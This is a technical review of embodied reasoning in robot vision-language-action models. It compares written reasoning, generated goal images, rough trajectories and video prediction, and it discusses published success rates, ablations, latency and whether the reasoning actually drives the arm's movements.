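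Only the movement line forecasts the near future. To make its training labels, a program checked which way the arm moved over the next four time steps of each recording and picked one of 729 stock phrases. Other AI models supplied most of the remaining labels for about 60,000 demonstrations, which took seven days. When the model writes "move down", it predicts the motion of its own arm. No line predicts what will happen to the sponge, so the forecast is closer to a rough version of the action than to a world model in the narrow sense.

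A later variant also writes the gripper's next four positions, which trace a short path across the image. It succeeded in 60% of 106 trials, against 69% for the original. This doesn't show whether the path helped, because the gap could be chance and the variant also moved the object boxes to an earlier line so that the model could reuse them for several steps.

The main test gave each policy 314 trials on a real arm, with familiar and unfamiliar objects, instructions and camera positions.

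| Policy | Success, familiar camera view (%) | Success, unfamiliar view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 44 | 30 |
| Text about subtasks only | 48 | 48 |
| All six lines | 66 | 64 |

Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gains of 22 and 34 points. The lines about movement, gripper and objects account for 18 of the 22 points and 16 of the 34. These lines mix a forecast with descriptions, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. Some of the largest gains came on instructions that needed interpreting. When the task was to put the edible object in the bowl, success in the familiar view rose from 25% to 88%.

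A person could also steer the arm by changing its written reasoning. On the hardest tasks, an operator could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the model's reasoning to match, and the arm followed the corrected text for five steps. Success rose from 32% to about 80%, while similar remarks helped the action-only policy much less.

### Three explanations for the gain

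In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) proposed three explanations for why written reasoning might help and designed training recipes to test each.

The text may improve the network's internal representations, since a model that has to name and locate a mushroom learns to notice it. If so, the model should keep the benefit when it stops writing. Three recipes therefore train on reasoning text and skip it when deployed:

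- In pre-training, the model learns to write the reasoning first and learns to act afterwards.
- In co-training, it learns both at once from separate examples.
- In reasoning dropout, it learns to write the text and then the action, but a random share of the examples contain no text, so it also learns to act without it.

The text may instead help the model learn in stages. Turning "move down" into a motor command is easier than turning an image into one, so the model could learn the easier step first. To test this, Chen and colleagues showed the model the reasoning during training but did not train it to write the reasoning. They again left the reasoning out of some examples.

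The last possibility is extra computation. Every token a model processes before acting gives it more steps of calculation, whatever the token means. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning with 100 to 300 meaningless filler tokens.

The comparison of recipes used LIBERO-90, the 90-task part of LIBERO, with a one-billion-parameter model and 13,500 test episodes per policy. The two most promising recipes were then tested on a real arm, with 111 trials per policy.

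| Training recipe | Writes reasoning when deployed | LIBERO-90 success (%) | Real-arm success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | no | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Full embodied chain of thought | yes | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Pre-training | no | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Co-training | no | 69.3 | not tested |
| Reasoning dropout | no | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Scaffold | no | 70.3 | not tested |
| Filler tokens | no | 63.4 to 63.9 | not tested |

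Filler tokens lowered success by almost four points, which is evidence against the computation explanation, at least for a model this small. The scaffold added about three points. Reasoning dropout scored six points higher than the scaffold, and the only difference between them is that with dropout the model must also learn to write the text. In simulation, then, most of the benefit came from learning to produce the reasoning, and producing it when deployed added almost nothing.

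Writing out the reasoning did help the real arm, where full reasoning beat dropout by 17 points, nearly three standard errors. It beat pre-training by only 8 points, which could be chance. Full reasoning beat the action-only policy by 27 points, and pre-training beat it by about 19. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 90 simulated tasks are so repetitive that the model can absorb the reasoning, whereas the real tasks vary more. Without the text, the dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When the target stood on a raised surface, full reasoning succeeded in 58% of attempts and dropout in 25%, although each policy had only about 12 attempts.

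The policies that skip the text choose three to four actions per second on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. With full reasoning, policies choose 0.3 to 0.5 per second on the same card without optimised software, and 1 to 1.2 with it on a much more expensive H100. Chen and colleagues describe their recipes as three times faster, but the difference is larger on equal hardware. They recommend full reasoning where success matters most, dropout for narrow sets of tasks and pre-training for varied ones.

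### Which lines help, and what happens with more data

The largest test so far is *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and other institutions. They added reasoning text to 978,743 robot trajectories, about 2,590 hours in total. Before using this collection at scale, they tested each kind of reasoning line separately on VLABench. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, generated the text and then the action, one token at a time.

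Each figure below is the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with writing no text. In the first column of results, the model trained only on benchmark data, with labels taken from the simulator. In the other two, it first trained on Bridge V2, the real-robot dataset that Zawalski and colleagues used, with labels produced by AI models and automatic tools. The last column adds reasoning dropout.

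| Text before the action | Simulator labels | Bridge V2 first | Bridge V2 first, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text (success rate, %) | 19.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Explanation | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement description | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Current gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Future gripper path in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
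| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Subtask, movement and path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| All lines | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

High-level lines of reasoning made no useful difference on their own. The only two kinds of line that helped by themselves were movement descriptions and gripper paths, which both describe the arm's upcoming motion in concrete terms. A movement description might be to go 3 cm back, 9 cm left and 3 cm down with the gripper open, and a path is a series of pixel positions that the gripper will pass through. The labels for both come from the motion the arm went on to make, so they are coarser versions of the action the model has to predict. The gain may come from splitting a hard prediction into a rough step and a precise one, without any foresight about how objects will respond.

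Unreliable labels clearly hurt performance. Object detectors place boxes slightly differently in frames that look almost the same, so a model trained on these labels learns to give inconsistent answers. Object boxes lowered performance by 6.1 points after training on Bridge V2, but by only 1.0 with reasoning dropout.

The researchers then added more annotated data, keeping all the lines, dropout and token-by-token actions. The table shows their results averaged over the four LIBERO suites and the five VLABench tracks.

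| Annotated data used first | Trajectories | Change on LIBERO | Change on VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate, %) | 0 | 93.4 | 28.1 |
| Bridge V2 | 43,807 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| + Fractal | 130,510 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| + MolmoAct | 138,412 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| + DROID | 213,094 | −2.0 | −3.1 |

The model performed worse when trained on more data, which the researchers attribute to compounding errors. During training, the text before each action comes from the labels, but at run time the model generates it, so a misplaced box or a wrong direction becomes part of the context for every later token, including the action. This explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't include a run on the same data without the text, so the decline could also come from noisier labels or differences between the robots. The test also used only up to about a fifth of the full collection.

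ERVLA instead uses the reasoning only as a training signal. Its VLM learns to write the text, but dropout removes it from some of the examples, and the deployed model skips it. A second network reads the VLM's internal state and generates the whole action chunk by denoising, so the action no longer follows a string of written words. During training, the VLM also proposes several candidate action chunks and estimates the error of each, which pushes its representations towards details that matter for movement. The action network has no access to these candidates, so it can't copy them.

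ERVLA, which learns from reasoning text in training but writes none when deployed, scored 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus and 53.2% on VLABench. Without the reasoning text in training, it scored 70.8% and 40.9%, about 16 and 12 points lower. Some policies similarly benefit from learning to predict video even though they don't generate it when deployed. ERVLA also kept improving as the researchers added annotated data. It beat π0.5, a strong VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, by only 1.4 points on LIBERO-Plus and 5.1 on VLABench.

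### Letting the model choose what to write

In the ablations above, researchers chose which lines to test. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, presented at a 2026 robotics conference) automates that choice by keeping the text that best predicts the human demonstrator's actions.

They start with seven kinds of line for every demonstrated step and randomly delete some from each example. One network then learns two roles. In the first, p, it sees the context C (the image and the task) and generates reasoning Z followed by an action A. In the second, q, it also sees the demonstrated action and generates reasoning to explain it. For each demonstration, q proposes several texts, and each one receives the weight

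w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A)

The method picks one text at random in proportion to these weights, and a new model trains on the chosen texts. Suppose each of two candidate texts has the same probability under both roles, so its weight is the probability of the demonstrated action given the text. If that probability is 0.6 after "move down" and 0.3 after a list of every object on the table, the movement text is twice as likely to be chosen.

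The method mostly kept the movement, gripper and subtask lines, and listed visible objects in only about 20% of examples. The gripper line in the sample texts has five positions, which matches an earlier variant that adds the next four positions to the current one, so this method probably also predicts future positions. On LIBERO-90, it shortened the text from 257 tokens to 129 and scored 79.5%, against 78.6% with all the lines and 75.9% with none. In simulation, the main gain over writing all the lines was shorter text.

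The differences were larger on a real arm. In this test the models skipped the text when deployed, and each figure covers 39 trials.

| Text used in training | Familiar tasks (%) | New target objects (%) | New scenes with distracting objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 44 | 54 |
| All seven lines | 90 | 36 | 64 |
| Random lines | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| Selected lines | 90 | 74 | 77 |

The model trained on all the lines did as well on familiar tasks as the one trained on selected lines, but scored 38 points lower with new target objects. That gap is too large to be chance, though the 13-point gap in the last column could be. Ganai and colleagues suggest that a fixed template makes the model attend to details that mislead it in new settings. The all-lines model also needed extra training to act without text, so the two models' training differed in more than the choice of lines.

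### Five seconds of writing for each movement

In Ganai and colleagues' tests, the model that wrote every line of its reasoning took more than five seconds per step, and the one that wrote only selected lines took about three. Objects sometimes slipped out of the gripper during the pauses. The delay comes from the amount of text generated, which Zawalski and colleagues put at 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA.

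Much of that text repeats. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, found that only 8.4% of the plan changes from one step to the next. Their method generates all the lines at the same time, using the previous step's text as context for each. An asynchronous version releases the action as soon as it is ready, while the text updates in the background. Neither version needs new training.

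| Version | Success in simulation (%) | Seconds per step | Success on a real arm (%) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3 | 5.0 | 64.0 | 5.6 |
| Lower-precision weights | 75.3 | 2.2 | 62.2 | 2.4 |
| Parallel text | 80.0 | 2.2 | 63.3 | 2.5 |
| Parallel text, asynchronous | 77.5 | 0.7 | 70.0 | 0.7 |

The speed-up is clear and success did not fall, but it is less certain that success improved. Each simulation score covers 400 trials, and most of the gain came from the suite of long tasks. Storing the network's weights at lower precision added five points on its own, which suggests that the original model's score is sensitive to small changes. On the real arm, the six-point gain over 180 trials could be due to chance. Even the fastest version chooses only about 1.5 actions per second, while Chen and colleagues' policies without text chose three to four on the same type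 of graphics card.

In the asynchronous version, the arm acts on text written earlier, and it still performs about as well as in the synchronous version. Either the text changes too slowly for the lag to matter, or the action depends only weakly on the text.

### Does the text drive the movement?

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the result, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. An arm could benefit from having learned to write out its reasoning even if its movements don't depend on the text, and it could also follow its text into a mistake. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a written plan and what the robot's actions bring about.

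Foutter and colleagues ran their experiments on self-driving models, not robot arms. In one experiment, an annotator compared the written reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. The later version, which had gone through reinforcement learning, often planned a better path even where its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

Foutter and colleagues broke each reasoning text into a scene description, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre. They then checked five links, such as whether the description fits the image and whether the planned path carries out the justification. A text passes only if all five hold. Rewarding a model for path accuracy alone produced consistent text in 43.4% of cases. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 61.4%, while the average path error grew from 4.17 to 4.32. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a text can pass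 without being faithful, because a policy could choose its path in some other way and write a matching explanation.

To test whether consistency helps in rare situations, they used an image generator to add fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 street scenes. The consistency-trained model responded appropriately, with text that matched its path, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They report a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes (five versus three).

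Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, ran a more direct test on a simulated robot arm controlled by DeepThinkVLA, which writes its reasoning and then outputs ten movements at once. As the text is written, a second model estimates whether it will turn out correct and, when the estimate is low, steers the next words towards better alternatives. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%.

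Yet across 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, the success rate hardly changed. In one case the model wrote that the gripper was holding the cream cheese when it wasn't, and correcting the sentence left the planned movements almost the same. The same technique did help Alpamayo 1.5, where it cut collisions by 30.4% on 300 difficult drives. In an earlier experiment that Karnik and colleagues cite, DeepThinkVLA's movements depended on which object the text named, but hardly at all on spatial words or the order of the steps. This may explain part of the difference. It would also fit Zawalski and colleagues' experiment, in which some of the human corrections told the arm where to find the right object.

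Duan and colleagues measured how much the model's written reasoning influenced its actions by cutting the text off after each line, making the model act immediately, and comparing that action with the one it chose after the full text. Skipping the text entirely changed the action relatively little. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the model having started from a version of OpenVLA that had learned to act without writing anything.

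Other policies depend heavily on their text. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with deliberately wrong text but left the images unchanged, and its F1 score for navigation decisions fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. When a policy relies on its text this much, errors in the text lead to errors in its actions. They also found that reasoning before acting helps weaker models and can harm stronger ones, much as extra planning time helped mainly the weaker planners in DIRECT.

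Lin and colleagues' remedy is to have the model output the action first and then explain it. In both driving and robot manipulation, this did better than reasoning first or not reasoning at all. But in the Aux-Think navigation experiment, explaining afterwards did six points worse than outputting only the action. Reversing the order also changes what the model learns in training, so Lin and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the text's influence on the action.

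## Generating an image of the near future before choosing an action

A picture of the scene a moment later shows how far to move and where the fingers should close, which a written line such as "move down" leaves out. Robot recordings already include such pictures, so developers don't need other AI models to produce labels, as they did for written reasoning. *CoT-VLA* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter VLA model to generate a goal image of the scene some frames ahead, and then a chunk of ten actions that should make the scene match it.

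### A picture first, then ten actions

A direct VLA model samples its action from the current image o_t and the instruction l:

a_t ~ P(a_t | o_t, l)

CoT-VLA samples twice:

ô_{t+n} ~ P(o_{t+n} | o_t, l)

a_t, …, a_{t+m} ~ P(a_t, …, a_{t+m} | o_t, l, ô_{t+n})

The model first generates a goal image ô_{t+n}, which shows the scene n frames ahead. It then generates an action chunk from the current image, the instruction and the goal image. If the instruction is to put a carrot on a plate, the goal image might show the gripper closed around the carrot, and the model then has to find the movements that get the gripper there. The robot carries out the chunk and takes a new camera image, and the model generates a new goal image.

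These two steps are the factors in the earlier factorisation, with one sampled future instead of a sum over all possible futures. The image step generates the scene as it would look in a successful demonstration. It doesn't take a candidate action as input, so it is a world model only in the broad sense.

Because the image step involves no actions, it can learn from ordinary video. A captioned clip supplies an early frame, a description and a later frame for the model to predict. Zhao and colleagues used two such collections, one of people working in kitchens and one of people handling everyday objects. The action step needs recorded motor commands, so they trained it only on robot demonstrations.

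It is unclear how much the videos contributed. They made up only about 7% of the training mix, and Zhao and colleagues did not test removing only the videos. Removing the entire first stage of training lowered average success on one real robot from 78.8% to 53.7%, but that stage also included a large collection of robot demonstrations.

CoT-VLA also uses different kinds of attention for the image and the actions. Attention determines which tokens a network can use to compute another. The model generates its 256 image tokens in order with causal attention, the usual scheme in language models, so each token can use only earlier ones. It outputs the 70 action tokens (ten actions of seven numbers each) all at once with full attention, so each can use all the others. This is faster than generating them in sequence, and a mistake in one number does not become an input to the next.

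### How much the image adds

To separate the effects of these changes, Zhao and colleagues started with a plain VLA model that had the same underlying network but generated no image and output one action at a time. They added action chunks, then full attention, then the goal image. Each addition raised the success rate on both LIBERO suites they used, Spatial and Goal, so on those suites the image helped even after the other two changes. Adding the goal image involved both training on future images and generating them at run time, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

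The main comparison, with OpenVLA, covers 500 episodes per suite for each of three random seeds. It is less informative about the effect of generating an image, because OpenVLA also lacks action chunks and full attention.

| Policy | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 78.3 | 92.5 | 68.3 | 50.5 | 72.4 |
| OpenVLA | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
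| CoT-VLA | 87.5 | 91.6 | 87.6 | 69.0 | 83.9 |

Zhao and colleagues report an average of 81.1% for CoT-VLA, which doesn't match its four suite scores. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by denoising and has no large language model, narrowly beat CoT-VLA on the Object suite. CoT-VLA's largest lead over OpenVLA is 15 points, on the suite of long tasks. Recordings of failures suggest one reason for the gains. When two tasks began with similar-looking scenes, the policies that predict actions directly sometimes carried out the wrong task, while CoT-VLA followed the instruction more reliably.

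The attention scheme may explain much of the lead. In *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which combines a similar scheme with written reasoning, the architecture alone outperformed standard decoders by 15.5%.

### Two real arms and a sevenfold slowdown

Each policy had ten trials in each of four categories on a real robot arm with the Bridge V2 setup, with partial credit for incomplete attempts.

| Test | SUSIE (%) | OpenVLA (%) | CoT-VLA (%) |
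|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered scenes | 30 | 75 | 65 |
| New object heights | 10 | 45 | 60 |
| Unfamiliar instructions | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Choosing the named object | 40 | 75 | 70 |
| Average | 25 | 59 | 61 |

The averages of CoT-VLA and OpenVLA differ by the equivalent of one trial out of 40. SUSIE generates a goal image with an image editor and passes it to a separate policy. Its images looked better than CoT-VLA's, but it performed far worse, especially with new objects and complicated instructions.

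The second real-robot test used a Franka arm on six tasks, with a separate model trained on 10 to 150 demonstrations for each task. CoT-VLA had the best average, 78.8%. Diffusion Policy was best on the tasks with a single fixed instruction but did worse when the instructions and objects varied. The 17% lead over the best earlier VLA model on real robots, reported in the abstract, must come mostly from this test, since the Bridge V2 results are nearly tied.

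Generating the image made CoT-VLA about seven times slower on average, even when it produced ten actions for each image. Zhao and colleagues describe image generation as the main bottleneck.

### When the picture is wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the model's performance depends on the goal image, using two tasks that combined unfamiliar steps, such as moving a green scallion to a book covered in apples. They recorded one demonstration of each task and compared how the model performed with its own goal images and with the true ones from the recording. They ran five trials per task in each condition.

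The robot succeeded once in ten trials with its own images and five times with the true images. If the two conditions were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The result still suggests that the movements depend on the image, since only the image changed. But a true future image also shows what the expert did next, as in the navigation experiments.

The robot failed half the time even with correct images, so the action step can also go wrong. In the Bridge V2 tests, Zhao and colleagues attribute CoT-VLA's lower scores on clutter and object choice to missed grasps, not to bad images. The arm executes ten actions before its next observation, so it can't correct its grip during them.

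The training procedure may contribute to both problems. The action step is trained on real future frames but receives generated ones at run time, so its training never includes flawed images. The same mismatch badly hurt the performance of the navigator that Wu and colleagues trained on perfect route forecasts.

### An image and a sentence at the same time

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *dVLA*, had a model generate a goal image, a sentence about the next subtask and an action chunk together. Their model builds on a language model that works by denoising. It starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The training loss is

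L = −E[ (1/t) Σ_i 1(token i is hidden) · log p(x_i | x_t) ]

where x_i is the correct token at position i, x_t is the sequence with some tokens hidden, and t, drawn at random between 0 and 1, sets how many are hidden. Image, text and action tokens all use this one loss, so the model might have to restore part of an action from the goal image, or part of the goal image from the action. The goal image shows roughly the moment when the action chunk ends, which is five steps ahead in LIBERO and 50 on the real arm.

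The ablation compares dVLA with a version that generates only actions.

| Test | Actions only | Goal image, text and actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO Object | 93.1% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO Goal | 92.8% | 98.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO average | 89.8% | 96.4% |
| Real arm, four tasks | 21 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

The LIBERO gain of 6.6 points over 2,000 episodes is too large to be noise in the test, but the five extra successes on the real arm could be chance. The ablation removes the image and the text together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Wen and colleagues also left the text out for simpler tasks to save time, so on some of those tasks the gain may come entirely from the image.

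Other policies reach similar scores without generating an image or text. Discrete Diffusion VLA, which also fills in hidden action tokens, scored 96.3%, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs whole action chunks in parallel, scored 95.5%. The image and text may have helped dVLA because its direct version, which outputs only actions, was weak. Wen and colleagues also report a 27.4-point lead over CoT-VLA, but their table shifts CoT-VLA's scores by one column, so its score on long tasks appears as its average. The actual gap is 12.5 points.

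In some of dVLA's failures, the goal image showed the mistake before the robot made it. One image showed an object stuck between the gripper and the edge of a box, and the robot then got it stuck there. Another showed the arm moving the wrong way before it did so. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model has learned physical regularities and that its images can help prevent unsafe actions. But the robot went ahead in both cases because no part of the system rejects bad images.

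A match between the image and the movement also does not show that the image guided the movement. The model generates both together, and each can influence the other, so the image may only depict an action the model was already converging on. The same doubt applies to written reasoning, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge.

Two methods for reusing earlier computation raised dVLA's speed in LIBERO from 1.3 to 2.9 actions per second but lowered its success rate by about half a point on the two suites Wen and colleagues compared.

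### Reasoning that stays inside the network

Generating images and text takes time, so *DualCoT-VLA* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps both as internal representations. It adds 20 extra inputs to a four-billion-parameter VLM, 16 for visual information and 4 for language. The VLM computes a vector for each, and a separate action network takes these vectors as input along with the rest of the VLM's output.

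During training, two helper networks shape what the extra inputs represent. One has to use the 16 visual lists to reconstruct the features that Depth Anything 3, a model that estimates distances in images, extracts from the camera view. The other, a small language model, has to use the 4 language lists to write a reasoning text about progress on the task, the positions of objects and the next movement. Zhong and colleagues discard both helpers at run time.

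The first stream, called a visual chain of thought, describes the current image, not a future one, and teaches the network to perceive depth. Only the text includes a prediction, which is of the robot's own movement. The ablation therefore doesn't test whether predicting a future image helps.

| Trained with | LIBERO Long (%) | LIBERO average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stream | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Depth only | 95.0 | 97.9 |
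| Text only | 96.0 | 97.4 |
| Both | 98.2 | 98.8 |

The full model failed in about 24 of 2,000 episodes, compared with 70 for the version with neither stream. About two thirds of that improvement came from the long tasks. The depth-only and text-only versions differ by about ten episodes, which is too few to rank them.

The speed advantage is much clearer. With the same VLM and action network, a decision took 76 milliseconds without reasoning, 83 with internal reasoning and 3,179 when the model wrote its reasoning out.

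### Rough movements in place of pictures

A goal image shows where things should end up but not how the joints should move to get there. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DualCoT-VLA, therefore argue in *ACoT-VLA* that the intermediate step should itself be a movement. Like CoT-VLA, their model works in two steps, but the first produces a rough action sequence instead of an image.

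The method builds on π0.5. A small added network generates 15 reference actions by denoising, one for every second step over a span of 30 steps. The action network uses this sequence to produce ten precise actions. A second added module extracts movement-related features from the VLM's internal state without producing a trajectory. The rough sequence forecasts the robot's own motion and does not represent objects, much like the movement descriptions and gripper paths that helped most in the tests of written reasoning.

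The ablations use LIBERO, with 2,000 episodes, and LIBERO-Plus, with about 10,000. Every version in the LIBERO-Plus column was trained on that benchmark's own varied demonstrations.

| Version | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with no intermediate step | 96.6 to 96.9 | 75.7 |
| Action network twice as large, no intermediate step | 97.6 | 74.9 |
| Movement features only | 98.1 | 80.4 |
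| Rough trajectory only | 98.3 | 83.7 |
| Both | 98.5 | 84.1 |

The 8.4-point gain on LIBERO-Plus is well beyond test noise, and the result with the larger action network shows that extra parameters alone don't explain it. With the trajectory alone, the gains came from shifted cameras (70.3% to 88.7%), noisy images (71.8% to 89.5%) and changed starting positions of the arm (41.7% to 63.5%). Scores under changed lighting or backgrounds fell by three to four points.

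However, the ablation's baseline is weak. The released π0.5, which was trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and not on LIBERO-Plus, scored 85.7% on the same test, ten points higher than the ablation's version. The ablation froze the VLM's language network, which probably hurt the baseline, so the rough trajectory may partly compensate for that. When both policies were trained only on LIBERO, without freezing the language network, the full ACoT-VLA scored 86.6% on LIBERO-Plus, 0.9 points higher than π0.5.

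On real robots, ACoT-VLA averaged 66.7% success across tasks such as wiping a stain and pouring water, while π0.5 averaged 61.0%. With 116 trials per policy, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The added modules increased the time per decision from 91 to 112 milliseconds, a small increase compared with CoT-VLA's.

These results support adding a rough trajectory, but they don't show that a trajectory works better than a goal image. *ACoT-VLA* doesn't test a version of the same network that generates an image in place of the trajectory. Its comparison table lists published scores of systems that differ in size, training data and design. The table also labels OpenVLA and π0 as policies with linguistic guidance, although OpenVLA outputs actions with no intermediate text.

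### Too few failures left to compare

LIBERO can't show whether generating an image first helps, because direct policies have nearly solved the benchmark. In the same table, π0.5 scores 96.9%, OpenVLA-OFT 97.1% and VLA-Adapter, another policy without goal images, 97.3%. At these success rates, the difference between two policies tested on 2,000 episodes each has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a gap of less than a point is weak evidence that one is better. dVLA leads Discrete Diffusion VLA by 0.1 points, or two episodes.

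Retraining and minor design choices add more variation. The two baseline figures for π0.5 in ACoT-VLA's ablations differ by 0.3 points on average and by 1.6 on the Goal suite. Changing the size of the network that generates the rough trajectory moved the LIBERO average between 97.0% and 98.3%, about as much as adding the trajectory did. Doubling the size of the action network raised the LIBERO score by about a point but slightly lowered the LIBERO-Plus score, so a small gain on LIBERO can be misleading.

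The Long suite leaves more room for improvement, since several baselines fail there at least 8% of the time, and harder benchmarks leave even more. DualCoT-VLA scored 55.1% on 24 RoboCasa tasks with a humanoid robot, while six direct policies scored between 39.0% and 48.8%. But Zhong and colleagues ran their ablation only on LIBERO, so it is unknown how much of that lead comes from the depth stream, the text stream or the rest of the design.

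## Removing the imagined future at run time

CoT-VLA ran about seven times slower because it generated one still image for each chunk of actions. World action models usually generate a short video instead, which takes even more computation. In March 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested whether a robot needs that video. They trained four versions of one model. One of them, Fast-WAM, learns to predict video during training but never generates any on the robot.

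### From video generator to robot policy

Developers usually start with a video generator trained on large amounts of ordinary footage. Fast-WAM starts from Wan2.2, the five-billion-parameter generator that was far too slow for navigation in Wu and colleagues' comparison. An encoder compresses the video frames into smaller arrays of numbers, called latents. A large network called a diffusion transformer then denoises them.

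The network learns to denoise through flow matching. Training mixes a clean latent x with random noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1, and the network has to output the direction from one to the other:

x_τ = (1 − τ) x + τ ε

target = ε − x

Suppose one number in the clean latent is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0. The halfway mix is 0.6, and the training target is the noise minus the clean value, 0.8. To generate the latent, the network starts from the noise and subtracts its estimate a little at a time. With ten steps and a perfect estimate, it subtracts 0.08 each time and ends at 0.2. In practice, the early estimates average over many possible videos, so later steps have to correct them, and each step requires another run of the network.

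To turn the generator into a robot policy, developers attach an action module, a smaller network that denoises a chunk of actions in the same way. In Fast-WAM, this module has about a billion parameters and outputs 32 actions at once. In this design, called a mixture of transformers, video and action tokens pass through separate weights but share attention layers, so the action module can use what the video network has computed.

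The term "world action model" comes from *DreamZero*'s paper, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). DreamZero encodes recent camera frames, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, then generates future frames and actions together by denoising. As the robot acts, real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, which stops errors in the predicted video from building up.

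Other designs generate video before actions. *TAPESTRY* (2026) describes some that generate a full video and pass it to a separate inverse dynamics module, which infers the actions. LingBot-VA, from *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), alternates between video and action tokens in one sequence. Like CoT-VLA's image step, both designs are world models only in the broad sense.

Denoising makes all of these models slow. According to *Speculative Action Generation for World Action Models* (2026), the mainstream design runs both the video network and the action network several times in sequence for every chunk. The video network is larger and handles far more tokens.

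### One model in four versions

The four versions share a backbone and differ in whether they learn to predict video and whether they generate it.

- Fast-WAM learns to predict future video and actions together. On the robot, it runs the video network once on the current camera image, and the action module then denoises the actions in ten steps. No future frames exist at any point.
- Fast-WAM-Joint has the same two objectives in training and denoises future video and actions together on the robot, as DreamZero does.
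- Fast-WAM-IDM generates the future video first and then infers the actions from it. IDM stands for inverse dynamics model.
- The last version learns only to output actions. It generates no video either, so it differs from Fast-WAM only in its training.

Fast-WAM's training loss is

L = L_act + λ L_vid

where L_act is the flow-matching error on the action chunk, L_vid is the same error on the future video latents, and λ sets the weight of the video part. The last version drops L_vid.

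The comparison works only if the action module has no access to future frames during training. Each training recording includes the frames that followed each action, and a module given them would learn to infer the action from its outcome. The robot would not have those frames, so the policy would fail much as the navigator trained on perfect route forecasts did.

Yuan and colleagues prevent this with an attention mask, a table that sets which tokens can use which others. Fast-WAM has three groups of tokens, for the current frame, the future frames and the actions. The future-frame tokens learn to predict what comes next. The action tokens can use the current frame but not the future frames. The current-frame tokens must not use the future frames either, or information about those frames would reach the action tokens indirectly. The video objective can therefore affect the actions only by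 changing the weights that process the current image.

### Eight points from learning, none from generating

The table gives success rates in percent. The RoboTwin rates are averages over the tidy and randomised scenes. The LIBERO rates are averages over four suites, including Long, which is also listed separately.

| Version | Learns to predict video | Generates video on the robot | RoboTwin | LIBERO | LIBERO Long |
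|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | yes | no | 91.8 | 97.6 | 95.2 |
| Joint | yes | yes | 90.6 | 98.5 | 96.8 |
| Video first | yes | yes | 91.3 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| No video training | no | no | 83.8 | 93.5 | 90.0 |

Learning to predict video during training added 8.0 points on RoboTwin. The two versions that generated the video at run time scored slightly below Fast-WAM there, so generating it gave no measurable gain. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be valuable mainly for what the network learns from it during training.

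The per-task scores are whole percentages across 50 tasks, which suggests 100 episodes per task in each kind of scene, or 10,000 per version. The version without video training has only even scores, so it probably had half as many episodes. Even so, an 8-point gap is more than ten times its standard error. Yuan and colleagues' tables don't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs, and that variation could easily account for the gap of about a point between the other three versions.

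The averages hide large differences on individual tasks. Each figure below averages the tidy and randomised scenes.

| RoboTwin task | Fast-WAM | Joint | Video first | No video training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a stapler | 93.5 | 51 | 53.5 | 80 |
| Place a can in a basket | 70 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 72 |
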